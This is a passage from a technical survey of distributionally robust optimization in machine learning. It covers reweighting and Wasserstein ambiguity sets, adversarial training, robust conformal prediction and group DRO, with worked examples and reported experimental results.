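Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, let the adversary reweight inputs but not labels. Every subpopulation then keeps the source's P(Y|X), so the set contains only covariate shifts. The adversary looks for inputs with a high expected loss, and an unlucky label no longer attracts weight. The dual form is the same as before, with the average loss at each input in place of the individual loss:

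$$\min_{\eta} \left\{ \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mathbb{E}[\ell_\theta \mid X] - \eta)_+\big] + \eta \right\}$$

This value is never higher than the CVaR over pairs, and the two are equal when the input determines the label.

Fitting a line through the origin to two groups of points shows how reweighting input-label pairs differs from reweighting inputs alone. For 85% of the points, x is positive and y equals x plus a large random error. For the other 15%, x is negative and y equals |x| exactly. ERM fits a slope of 1, which leaves an average error of 1 on the minority. The average error on the majority is 0.80, all from noise that no line could remove. An adversary that reweights pairs mostly upweights majority points with large random errors, whereas one that can reweight only inputs upweights the minority.

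The expected loss at an input is hard to estimate when the data contain only one label for it. If several annotators have labelled each input, the developer can average their labels. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues require the weights to change smoothly between similar inputs, so that random errors partly cancel among neighbours. A constant sets how quickly the weights may change. If it is zero, all inputs have the same weight and the method becomes ERM, and if it is unlimited, the method becomes DRO over pairs. The smoothness approach needs more data in high dimensions. In their simulations with up to ten input dimensions, 500 examples were enough for the input-only method to do substantially better than the alternatives, but with 50 dimensions it needed more than 1,000.

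The first task on real data was to predict how similar people find two words, with 1,989 individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 as training data. ERM had a low average error but was close to random guessing on the worst 5% or so of word pairs. DRO over pairs of inputs and labels cut the error on the worst pairs by nearly half, and input-only DRO reduced it further.

They also used the COMPAS dataset to predict whether people with a criminal record would reoffend, and split the test set in two by each of seven attributes, such as age, sex and race. For each split they recorded the higher of the two groups' error rates. ERM's error was about 38% on six of the splits and 45% on the split between young people and everyone else. CVaR over pairs raised the error by 1 to 7 percentage points. With a suitable smoothness constant, input-only DRO lowered it by 1 to 3 points on six splits and made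 no clear difference on the youth split. These gains are small, but the comparison with CVaR over pairs shows how much reweighting noisy labels can increase the error.

Fixing P(Y|X) is a strong assumption for such data. Duchi and colleagues note that unrecorded factors such as income or location probably affect reoffending and differ between racial groups. They therefore offer a version that lets unrecorded factors change the expected loss at a given input by up to a chosen amount δ. As δ grows, the adversary can change the labels more freely, and the method approaches DRO over pairs.

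### Groups missing from the training data

The target could also include a group C that makes up 10% of it and whose inputs resemble nothing in the source. Like the 41-year-olds in the earlier example, C has an infinite likelihood ratio. No KL or chi-square ball contains this target, however large the radius, and neither does any CVaR set, since CVaR caps the ratio at 1/α. The same would hold if C made up 1% of the target. These sets contain only distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to the source, meaning they give zero probability wherever the source does. If the loss on C is 10 and A and B keep their relative sizes, the risk is 0.9 × 0.17 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1.15, far above the certificate of 0.45.

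A reweighting set can contain a group's distribution only if the group's records fall inside the support of the source distribution. For example, it can contain the distribution of a new hospital whose patients have the same kinds of records and labels as patients already in the data, only in different proportions.

In Duchi and Namkoong's experiment, when the training data had no typewritten digits, DRO lowered the error on them by only about half a percentage point. The error on nines fell from 30.1% to 26.0%, but the error on sixes rose from 35.6% to 38.4%. By comparison, adding six typewritten images of each digit to the training data lowered ERM's overall error by more than five points.

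DRO can improve predictions even for a group missing from the training data. Duchi and colleagues trained linear models to predict quality ratings from the chemical properties of 1,500 red wines, then tested them on white wines. Input-only DRO had a lower loss than both ERM and DRO over pairs, both overall and on the hardest fractions of the white wines. The certificate cannot explain this result, because white wines are not a subpopulation of red wines and their chemistry is likely to differ. A model with more even errors across red wines may rely less on patterns peculiar to the most common ones.

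### Letting some probability leave the support

Some divergences allow the target to include groups absent from the source. When a share a of the target falls where the source has zero probability, its contribution to the divergence is a times the limit of φ(r)/r as r grows. This limit is infinite for KL and chi-square, 1/2 for total variation distance, where φ(r) = |r − 1|/2, and 1 for Burg entropy, where φ(r) = −log r + r − 1. With either total variation or Burg entropy, a ball of limited radius can contain a target with some members of group C.

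The adversary may also move this probability to any other outcome. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) point out in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that, for Burg entropy, the radius limits how much probability the adversary can move but not how extreme the new outcome can be. The worst case therefore depends on the highest possible loss, even if no loss close to it ever occurs.

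Chen, Berrett and colleagues describe three related sets in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026). Trimming deletes a share ε of the source and rescales the rest, which gives CVaR at α = 1 − ε. Contamination, which comes from Peter Huber's work in robust statistics, scales the whole source down to a share 1 − ε and adds a share ε of any other distribution. A total variation ball allows both deletion and addition. The table applies all three sets to the model with losses of 0.1 and 0.8, for ε = 0.1.

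| Set | Worst-case risk | Highest possible loss 1 | Highest possible loss 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | average over the worst 90% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Contamination | 0.9 × average + 0.1 × highest loss | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Total variation | 0.9 × average over the worst 90% + 0.1 × highest loss | 0.26 | 1.16 |

The target with 10% from group C belongs to the contamination and total variation sets but not to the trimming set. If the loss is unbounded, as with squared error on unbounded data, the worst-case risk over the contamination and total variation sets is infinite for every model, so DRO cannot choose between them. Much of the literature avoids this problem by excluding distributions that contain new groups. Kuhn and colleagues note that most work on total variation uses a restricted ball, which contains only distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to the training distribution.

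Chen and colleagues keep the new groups but confine the adversary to a bounded region called the bulk. They use one part of the training data to choose the region's shape, for example an ellipsoid around the mean, and another part to set its size so that it holds at least a share 1 − γ of the source with high probability. The adversary may put a share ε of the target anywhere in the bulk, including places where the source has no data. Training then minimizes (1 − ε) times the average loss plus ε times the highest loss in the bulk. Their certificate must include an additional term for what lies outside the bulk. That term and the true amount of contamination depend on the target distribution, so a developer generally cannot compute them from the training data.

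Chen and colleagues tested this on California house prices, training linear models on the eastern half of the data and testing them on the westernmost fifth. The average error was about $107,000 for their method, $127,000 for ERM and $130,000 for CVaR. Reweighting the eastern houses, as CVaR does, evidently did not make up for the lack of western data. The bulk in this test combined an ellipsoid of house features with an interval of prices, so the adversary could pair familiar features with unfamiliar prices. CVaR can only give such pairs more weight if they already occur in the training data.

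They also classified online comments as toxic or not and measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, defined by the label and the identities that the comments mention. Worst-group accuracy was 2% for ERM, 23% for CVaR and 25% for chi-square DRO. Group DRO, which uses group labels in training, reached 46%, and adding contamination within the bulk raised this to 52%. All 16 groups occur in the training data, so missing groups cannot explain CVaR's low score.

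### Balls around a finite sample

Absolute continuity causes a further problem when the ball is centered on the training sample rather than the source distribution. A sample of n examples gives positive probability to at most n points. If the data are continuous, such as exact heights or temperatures, the source distribution gives each of those points zero probability. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) note in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* that an f-divergence ball around the sample contains such a distribution only if it contains every distribution. A useful ball of this kind therefore excludes the distribution that produced the data, even when there is no shift.

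The certificate can still be approximately right, because the worst-case risk computed from the sample is an estimate of the worst-case risk over the ball around P, which does contain continuous distributions. Duchi and Namkoong prove that for bounded losses and a model class of limited complexity, the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for chi-square. It shrinks more slowly for divergences that penalize large ratios less, because the adversary can then put very high weights on rare examples, and a sample contains few of those. If φ grows like $r^{1.5}$, for example, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. Liu, Van Parys and Lam instead combine KL with a small allowance for moving the data, so that the ball around the sample can contain continuous distributions.

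Even when source and target have the same support, a likelihood ratio does not measure how similar two data points are. Gao and Kleywegt demonstrate this with a photograph taken by a device that loses contrast, making black pixels lighter and white pixels darker. They compare the distribution of grey levels in the recorded image with those in the true image and in a version so dark that it shows little detail. The KL divergence from the recorded image is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball around the recorded image that contains the true image also contains the dark one. The Wasserstein distance gives the opposite order, with 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one.

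## Small movements of the data

In a movement set, the adversary changes the examples instead of their weights. It can move them to where the source has no data, so the set can contain the population with 41-year-olds from the earlier example.

### The budget for moving data

Write z for an example, meaning an input together with its label, and d(z, z′) for the distance between two examples. Researchers call this function the ground distance. A transport plan π sets how much probability moves from each z to each z′. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance under the cheapest plan:

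$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,[\,d(z,z')\,]$$

Here Π(P,Q) is the collection of all plans that start from P and end at Q.

The radius of a Wasserstein ball limits only the average distance that examples move. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move every example by 0.1, or move 1% of the examples by 10 and leave the rest unchanged.

Moving a few examples far is often more harmful than moving all of them slightly, as an example in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* illustrates. Every source example has the value 0, and no value can exceed 2. The model's loss is 0 up to the value 1 and then rises by 1 per unit. If the adversary moves every example by 0.1, the loss stays at 0, but if it moves 5% of the examples to 2, it uses the same budget (0.05 × 2 = 0.1) and raises the risk to 0.05, the worst case for that budget.

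The dual form replaces the search over distributions with a separate search for each example. Gao and Kleywegt prove under very general conditions that

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\epsilon} R_Q(\theta) \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(\ell_\theta(z') - \lambda\, d(z,z')\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

The number λ is a penalty per unit of distance, and the adversary moves a data point only if the loss rises by more than the penalty for the move. In the example, moving from 0 to 2 adds 1 to the loss and incurs a penalty of 2λ, so the right-hand side is 0.1λ + max(0, 1 − 2λ). It is smallest at λ = 0.5, where it equals 0.05, as before.

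Gao and Kleywegt also show that if a ball around n training examples contains a worst-case distribution, it contains one that sends all of each example's probability to a single point, except for at most one example whose probability is split between two points.

### When robustness becomes a penalty

Now remove the upper limit of 2 from the example. Moving 1% of the data to 10 gives a risk of 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, and moving 0.1% to 100 gives 0.099. As the adversary sends an ever smaller share ever farther, the risk approaches 0.1 without reaching it. This limit is the radius times the steepest slope of the loss. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the same holds for any loss that is convex in the data, provided the data can take any value:

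$$\sup_{Q:\,W(\hat{P}_n,Q)\le\epsilon} R_Q(\theta) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_\theta(z_i) \;+\; \epsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell_\theta)$$

Lip is the Lipschitz constant of the model's loss, so DRO becomes ERM plus a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its data. If the data are bounded or the loss is not convex, the right-hand side is still an upper bound, but it can be loose. For example, with the limit of 2 in place, the formula gives 0.1, while the true worst case is 0.05.

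*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015) applied Wasserstein balls to logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a label from a weighted sum of the inputs. If the adversary can move inputs but not labels, and d is ordinary Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the weight vector. Statisticians already penalized this length to prevent overfitting. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical models, on data where both labels are equally common.

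| Model | Average loss | Length of weight vector | Worst case, radius 0.1 | Worst case, radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, large weights | 0.30 | 2 | 0.50 | 6.30 |
| B, small weights | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.90 |
| C, always predicts 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

ERM selects A. DRO selects B at a radius of 0.1 and C, which ignores the inputs, at a radius of 3. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof of a similar result for investments: as the radius grows without limit, the robust choice is to divide the money equally among all available assets, whatever their past returns.

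The penalty does not affect which model is chosen if it is the same for every model. In the earlier test with two products, costs rise fastest when units are missing, at 3 and 5 per unit, and these rates do not depend on the order. The penalty is therefore the same for every order, so DRO over an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would have given the same order as ERM.

### Limiting every movement

Some Wasserstein sets limit the largest movement instead of the average. The adversary can then no longer save up its budget for a few examples, and the worst-case risk becomes

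$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z':\,d(z,z')\le\epsilon} \ell_\theta(z')\Big]$$

In the example with all source data at 0, the worst-case risk stays at 0 if each movement is limited to 0.1. The adversary can raise the risk only if the limit exceeds 1.

This formula is also the objective of adversarial training, a defence against adversarial examples. These are inputs altered in ways too small for people to notice but which cause a model to make mistakes. At each training step, the developer searches for the most harmful small change to each image and trains the model on the changed image. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) notes that f-divergence sets don't seem as strongly connected to adversarial training.

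In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove that finding the most harmful change is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit whose output has a kink. Practical methods therefore approximate this change and may miss the worst case. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the penalty weight λ in the dual instead of the radius, and by penalizing squared distance. For each training example, they then look for the z′ that maximizes the loss minus the penalty for the move. If the loss is smooth and λ exceeds a bound on its curvature, the penalty grows faster than the loss can, so this difference has only one peak and simple gradient steps find it.

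The training method of Sinha and colleagues took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training methods. It matched or outperformed those methods against imperceptible changes, and it provided a certificate that the developer can compute from the data. However, a high penalty on moving the data corresponds to a small radius, so they offer their guarantees for "small to moderate" amounts of robustness, which may be far less than a change of domain requires.

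### The radius a new domain needs

Suppose the average input in a new domain differs from the source average by 3. Any transport plan must then move the data by at least 3 on average, because movements in different directions partly cancel in the mean but still add to the average distance moved. A ball with a radius below 3 therefore cannot contain the new domain. A radius of exactly 3 is enough if every example moves by 3 in the same direction.

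If the spread changes too, the distance can be larger. Kuhn and colleagues give a lower bound for the version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared movements and then takes the square root. For a single variable, the squared distance is at least the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the mean shifts by 3 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 5, the distance is at least √(9 + 16) = 5, and exactly 5 if both distributions are normal.

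A ball large enough to contain the new domain also contains many distributions that will never occur. If half of a population is aged 30 and half is aged 40, a ball with a radius of 3 years contains the population with 80% 40-year-olds and the one in which everyone is three years older. It also contains one in which 3% of people are 140 years old, since moving 3% of the data by 100 years is an average movement of 3 years. A developer can exclude impossible ages by restricting the values the data can take. Implausible combinations of permitted values, such as a 30-year-old with 25 years of work experience, are harder to exclude.

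Robust training has to guard against all of these distributions at once, which is why a radius of 3 in the table above led to a model that ignores its inputs. The new domain might differ from the source in only one direction, but the penalty on the weights applies to every direction.

### Flipped labels

Whether a movement set includes wrong or changed labels depends on how much distance changing a label adds. If flipping a label adds a distance of k, a radius of r lets the adversary flip a fraction r/k of the labels. With r = 0.1 and k = 1, it can flip 10% of them if it moves no inputs. It can give an input a label that the input never has in the training data, which an adversary that only reweights the data cannot do.

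*A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019) interprets this cost as the reliability of the labels. An infinite cost means the labels contain no errors, and it gives logistic regression with a simple penalty on the weights. Sinha and colleagues also use an infinite cost when protecting only against changes to the inputs. Their certificate then excludes any distribution with different class proportions, because the adversary cannot move probability from one class to another.

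When the cost of flipping a label is zero, the adversary can flip every label, whatever the radius. Logistic regression then does best by predicting 50% for every input. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) compares infinite and zero costs on ten handwritten threes and eights. With an infinite cost, the worst-case images become more distorted as the radius grows but keep their labels, while with a cost of zero some labels flip as well.

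With a finite cost, the set includes some concept shifts, but it must also include every other way of flipping the same fraction of labels. For example, a ball with r/k = 0.1 covers a change in the labels of 10% of people, whether those people are all students or a random selection.

### What counts as a small change

For images, the most obvious ground distance compares two images pixel by pixel. Take greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and use Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. The following changes then have these distances:

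| Change to the image | Distance |
|---|---|
| Noise that changes every pixel by 0.01 | 1 |
| A camera that makes every pixel brighter by 0.1 | 10 |
| A white patch of 10 by 10 pixels turned black | 10 |
| Black and white stripes, one pixel wide, shifted sideways by one pixel | 100 |

People would hardly notice the stripes moving, but this change produces the largest possible distance between two images of this size. If the white patch is a tumor, the third change removes what the model is supposed to detect, yet it is no larger than the change in brightness. A developer who limits every movement to 10 to cover the brighter camera therefore also lets the adversary erase the tumor. With an infinite cost for label changes, the altered image keeps the label "tumor", so the model trains on mislabeled examples.

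Pixel distance is therefore small for faint noise and large for a change of camera, season or hospital. When trees lose their leaves or a laboratory stains its tissue slides differently, a large share of the pixels can change even though the correct labels stay the same.

*Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2021) shows how much the choice matters in a small supply network. Three intermediate nodes can fail, and the planner must decide how much capacity to build before knowing which will. Failures are so rare that a planner using only the observed data needed at least 1,000 observations to come within 5% of the lowest possible expected cost. A Wasserstein set with a radius of 0.001 did much better with the same data. Its ground distance counted the nodes whose state differed, so if the records contained no failures, the adversary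 could give a probability of 0.001 to one particular node failing, or a third of that to all three failing at once.

Subramanyam and colleagues also tried a distance that equals 1 between any two different states. The Wasserstein distance then becomes the total variation distance, and the failure of all three nodes is as near to normal operation as the failure of one. The adversary moves probability only to total failure, where no amount of capacity would help. At every radius, the resulting plan cost at least as much as the one based on observed data alone. They recommend a distance that places states with similar probabilities close together and rarer states farther from normal operation.

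A developer can also adapt the distance to images. Sinha and colleagues note that setting the distance to infinity for changes outside a chosen region of the image can rule those changes out. The developer can also measure the distance between the features that a neural network computes from the images. Photographs of the same street by day and by night may then be close together, but only if the network already computes similar features for both.

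### Synthetic and natural changes to photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues examined whether robustness to synthetic changes carries over to natural ones. They tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions altered existing images, for example with noise, blur, simulated fog or adversarial changes. The natural conditions used unaltered images, such as those in ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers had collected to reproduce ImageNet's original test set.

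More accurate classifiers tend to do better on both old and new photographs, so accuracy on the new ones is a poor measure of robustness by itself. Taori and colleagues measured how the two accuracies were related across 78 ordinary models, then defined a model's effective robustness as its accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy predicted from its performance on the old ones. A model with a predicted accuracy of 65% and an actual accuracy of 67% has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

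Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always work. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

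Adversarially trained models showed effective robustness when the test used the worst of several neighbouring video frames, exceeding the predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. This fits the theory, since neighbouring frames are usually close in pixel distance, while new photographs of different objects are not. But adversarial training lowers accuracy in general. Among models with the ResNet-50 architecture, the adversarially trained ones were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on these frames than the ordinary one, for the two datasets respectively.

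The theory does not explain every result, because robust training sometimes helps with shifts outside its set, as it did with the red and white wines. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. A painting of a dog differs from a photograph of one by more than a small change to the pixels, so the certificate does not cover this shift.

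These results describe classifiers from 2020. Their evidence about movement sets comes mainly from adversarial training, because Taori and colleagues knew of no ImageNet models trained with other forms of DRO to include.

### Corrupted images and a fixed budget

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested movement sets on ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions at five levels of severity to ImageNet photographs. Without retraining the classifier, they had it return a set of possible labels for each image, aiming for the set to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. The percentage of sets that contain the correct label is called coverage.

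Each of 1,000 clean images was given a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. The ordinary method sets its threshold at roughly the 90th percentile of these scores and includes every label whose score would not exceed it. The method's coverage under added noise fell from 87% at the lowest severity to 50% at the highest.

The shift-aware methods use a ground distance on the scores instead of the pixels. If corruption raises every score by at most η, adding η to the threshold preserves coverage. A broader set also allows a share ρ of the scores to change by any amount, which the method handles by using a higher percentile. For this broader set, Long and colleagues set η to 0.002 and ρ to 0.02, choosing these values so that one of the methods would reach 90% coverage at the lowest severity.

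With this budget, the most reliable method achieved coverage of at least 90% in at least 90% of repeated trials at the two lowest severities of noise, motion blur and fog. At higher severities, the shift exceeded the budget and all the methods deteriorated. The protection also made the predictions less precise. Under the mildest motion blur, the method's coverage was 96% with a median of 6.8 labels per image, compared with 87% and 1.8 labels for the ordinary method. A DRO version for the same set returned all 1,000 labels in 34% of trials, which guarantees coverage but gives no information about the image.

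A second test involved predicting where vehicles would be six seconds later, with the prediction error in metres as the score. Long and colleagues calibrated the ordinary method on vehicles driving straight ahead, and its coverage on turning vehicles was only 67%. A budget of 8 metres raised coverage to about 92% but increased the radius of the predicted area from 20 to 31 metres. Moving from Boston to Singapore was a much smaller shift by this measure than moving from straight driving to turning, since the 90th percentile of the errors was about 24 metres in both cities.

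All the shift-aware methods require the developer to supply the budget. Long and colleagues list estimating the budget from data, and accounting for the error in that estimate, as an open problem.

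## Known groups, unseen groups and new domains

Group DRO lets the adversary change only the proportions of groups that the developer has labelled in advance. It allows any change in those proportions, so the developer does not have to choose a radius. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied the method to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

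### The worst mixture is a single group

If the m groups have distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$, the ambiguity set contains every mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g=1}^m q_g = 1\Big\}$$

Write $R_g$ for the model's risk on group g. The risk under a mixture is the weighted average of the group risks, so for any shares q

$$\sum_g q_g R_g \;\le\; \sum_g q_g \max_h R_h \;=\; \max_h R_h$$

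Equality holds when q puts all its weight on the group with the highest risk. The worst-case risk over infinitely many mixtures is therefore the largest of the m group risks.

The earlier model has a loss of 0.1 on group A and 0.8 on group B, so its worst-case risk is 0.8, the risk in a population made up only of B. This holds whether B makes up 10% of the training data or 0.1%. A developer who uses CVaR has to guess the size of the smallest important group. Group DRO instead requires a group label for every training and validation example, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists as a drawback.

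The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight per group. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, rescales the weights so they add up to 1, and then adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss. The trained model does not need group labels to make predictions.

One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows photographed birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. The four groups combine the type of bird with the type of background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds against land. In a second dataset, CelebA, the model sorts photographs of celebrities into blond and dark-haired. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.

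Group DRO initially brought no benefit on CelebA. Both it and ERM classified virtually every training image correctly, but reached only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of test images. A network that fits all its training data has almost no loss on any group, so minimizing the worst group's loss is then little different from minimizing the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues then stopped training before the networks fit all the data. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% with ERM, and on Waterbirds it was 86.0% with group DRO and 6.7% with ERM. Average accuracy was at most three percentage points lower with group DRO. The certificate bounds the risk under each group's distribution, but training uses only a sample from that distribution, and a network can easily memorize a sample of 56 images.

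### What a change of proportions includes

Group proportions can change for ordinary reasons. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) divides patients into groups by the combination of medical tests they received. How common each combination is depends on which tests doctors ordered when the data were collected, so the proportions may change as clinical practice changes.

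A change in group proportions can also be a concept shift. Suppose the training data include West Virginia and Maryland as labelled groups, and a certain census record is equally common in both states. The employment rate among people with this record is 70% in West Virginia and 50% in Maryland, so in a mixture with a share q of Maryland it is 70% − 20% × q. Because P(Y|X) changes with q, the set of mixtures contains concept shifts that a set restricted to covariate shifts excludes. The set only covers rates between 50% and 70%, so it does not include a state where the rate is 30%.

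Group DRO's guarantee may be weak even for shifts inside the set, because group DRO cannot supply information the model lacks. If the model cannot tell which state a person lives in, predicting "employed" for this record is wrong 30% of the time in West Virginia and 50% in Maryland. Predicting "not employed" is wrong 70% and 50% of the time. The worst-case error is at least 50% either way, so the guarantee for this record is no better than a coin toss.

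Unequal noise across groups is a separate problem. If no model can get below 40% error on one group, the worst-case objective doesn't improve when the error on another group falls from 39% to 5%. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a variant that subtracts a baseline, such as the variance of the domain's labels, from each domain's risk so that noisy domains don't dominate training.

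### Groups absent from training

A group with no training examples has no risk that the developer can compute, so it plays no part in the maximum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use the term attribute generalization for the task of coping with such groups. They describe an input by its core features, which represent the label, and by attributes such as the background of a photograph. An attribute value a is unseen if

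$$p_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\text{test}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) > 0$$

Examples with the label y and these core features never have the attribute in the training data but sometimes have it in the test data. Three of the twelve datasets that Yang and colleagues assembled have this kind of shift. Waterbirds and CelebA do not, because every group in them has some training images.

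If the 56 waterbirds on land were removed from the Waterbirds training set, group DRO would have no basis for preferring a rule that looks only at the bird over one that answers "waterbird" only if the bird looks like one and the background is water. Both rules would make no errors on the remaining groups (landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water), so both would have a worst-group training error of zero. However, the second rule would be wrong on every waterbird on land.

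### Shifts within a group

The mixture set also holds the distribution within each group fixed. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, relax this by placing a small movement set around every group:

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{\sum_g q_g Q_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g q_g = 1,\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon_g\Big\}$$

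A bound on $W_\infty$ limits the largest distance that any example moves, rather than the average. The distance is measured between features in the network's second-to-last layer, and it is infinite if the label changes. During training, the adversary moves each example's features by up to $\epsilon_g$ in a direction that increases the loss, then shifts weight towards the group with the highest resulting loss. The objective is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, because the adversary may reach features that no real image produces.

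To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group between training and test. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in the test. In the third dataset, which contains handwritten digits in red or green, the test images in one group were rotated by 90 degrees. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. The unshifted Waterbirds figures come from a version in which Jo and colleagues had corrected the labels of three species.

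| Dataset | Group DRO, unshifted | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical set, unshifted | Hierarchical set, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |

Glasses alone lowered group DRO's accuracy on CelebA by almost 30 percentage points, and the hierarchical set recovered about 12 of them. The gain on the digits is less certain, because group DRO's results there varied by about eight points between runs. Jo and colleagues also tried an ordinary Wasserstein ball around all the data, with the same feature distance. Worst-group accuracy on the shifted Waterbirds and CelebA was far lower with this ball at every radius, because it does not include distributions in which a rare group becomes common.

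They set the radius of each group to $\epsilon_g = \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. In the original CelebA data, the largest group has 71,629 images, so its radius is about a seventh of the radius for blond men. To choose ε, they arrange the examples of each group in a line with t-SNE, a method that places examples with similar features close together. They hold out the fifth at one end of the line, train on the rest, and repeat this with the fifth at the other end. They then pick the ε with the best accuracy on the smallest group. The waterbirds at one end of the line mostly had long beaks, and those at the other end mostly had short ones. Duchi and Namkoong choose a radius in a similar way, but they sort the data by label value.

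This procedure, like other ways of tuning a radius on the source data, cannot measure how far something new, such as glasses, would move the features. Dividing by $\sqrt{n_g}$ also suits sampling error better than a real shift. With ten times as many photographs of blond men without glasses, their radius would shrink by about two thirds, but adding glasses would move the features just as far.

The radius also has no fixed meaning, because it measures distance between features that the network learns during training. If the network doubles all its features and halves the weights of its last layer, its predictions stay the same, but a movement of a given size in feature space affects them half as much.

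### Groups drawn along the wrong attribute

Even if every kind of example occurs in training, the groups may divide the data unhelpfully. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two groups of equal size. If the example is restated with birds, half the images in each group have a water background and half a land background. The table shows the percentage of waterbirds for each background.

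| Background | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mixture with a share q of group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 50% | 0% | 50% × q |
| Water | 100% | 50% | 50% + 50% × q |

Waterbirds are 50 percentage points more common over water than over land, whatever the value of q. Giving more weight to group 2 adds landbirds over water, which weaken the false correlation, but also landbirds over land, which strengthen it. No mixture of the groups therefore makes the background uninformative. If the groups were instead the four combinations of bird and background, giving them equal shares would make the background uninformative.

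Zhou and colleagues then deliberately divided CelebA into two poorly chosen groups. The first contained most of the dark-haired men, some of the dark-haired women and all the blond women. The second contained all the blond men, an equal number of dark-haired men and the remaining dark-haired women. Blond men are 1,387 of the 51,523 people in the second group, so they make up at most 2.7% of any mixture of the two groups, whereas they could make up 100% if each combination of sex and hair colour had its own group.

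Worst-group accuracy was always measured on the four combinations. Group DRO reached 86.1% when trained with the correct groups and 42.9% when trained with the misdrawn ones. ERM, which uses no groups, reached 40.1%. Misdrawing the groups removed almost all of the benefit of group DRO, although the images and labels were the same.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, group-conditional DRO, also lets the adversary reweight examples within a group. On the misdrawn CelebA groups, the adversary could give an example up to ten times its usual weight within the group, so blond men could make up about 27% of the second group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 82.9%, while average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with an average of 95.9% for ERM. However, they chose their settings by the accuracy on correctly drawn groups in the validation data, which a developer who does not know the right groups cannot do.

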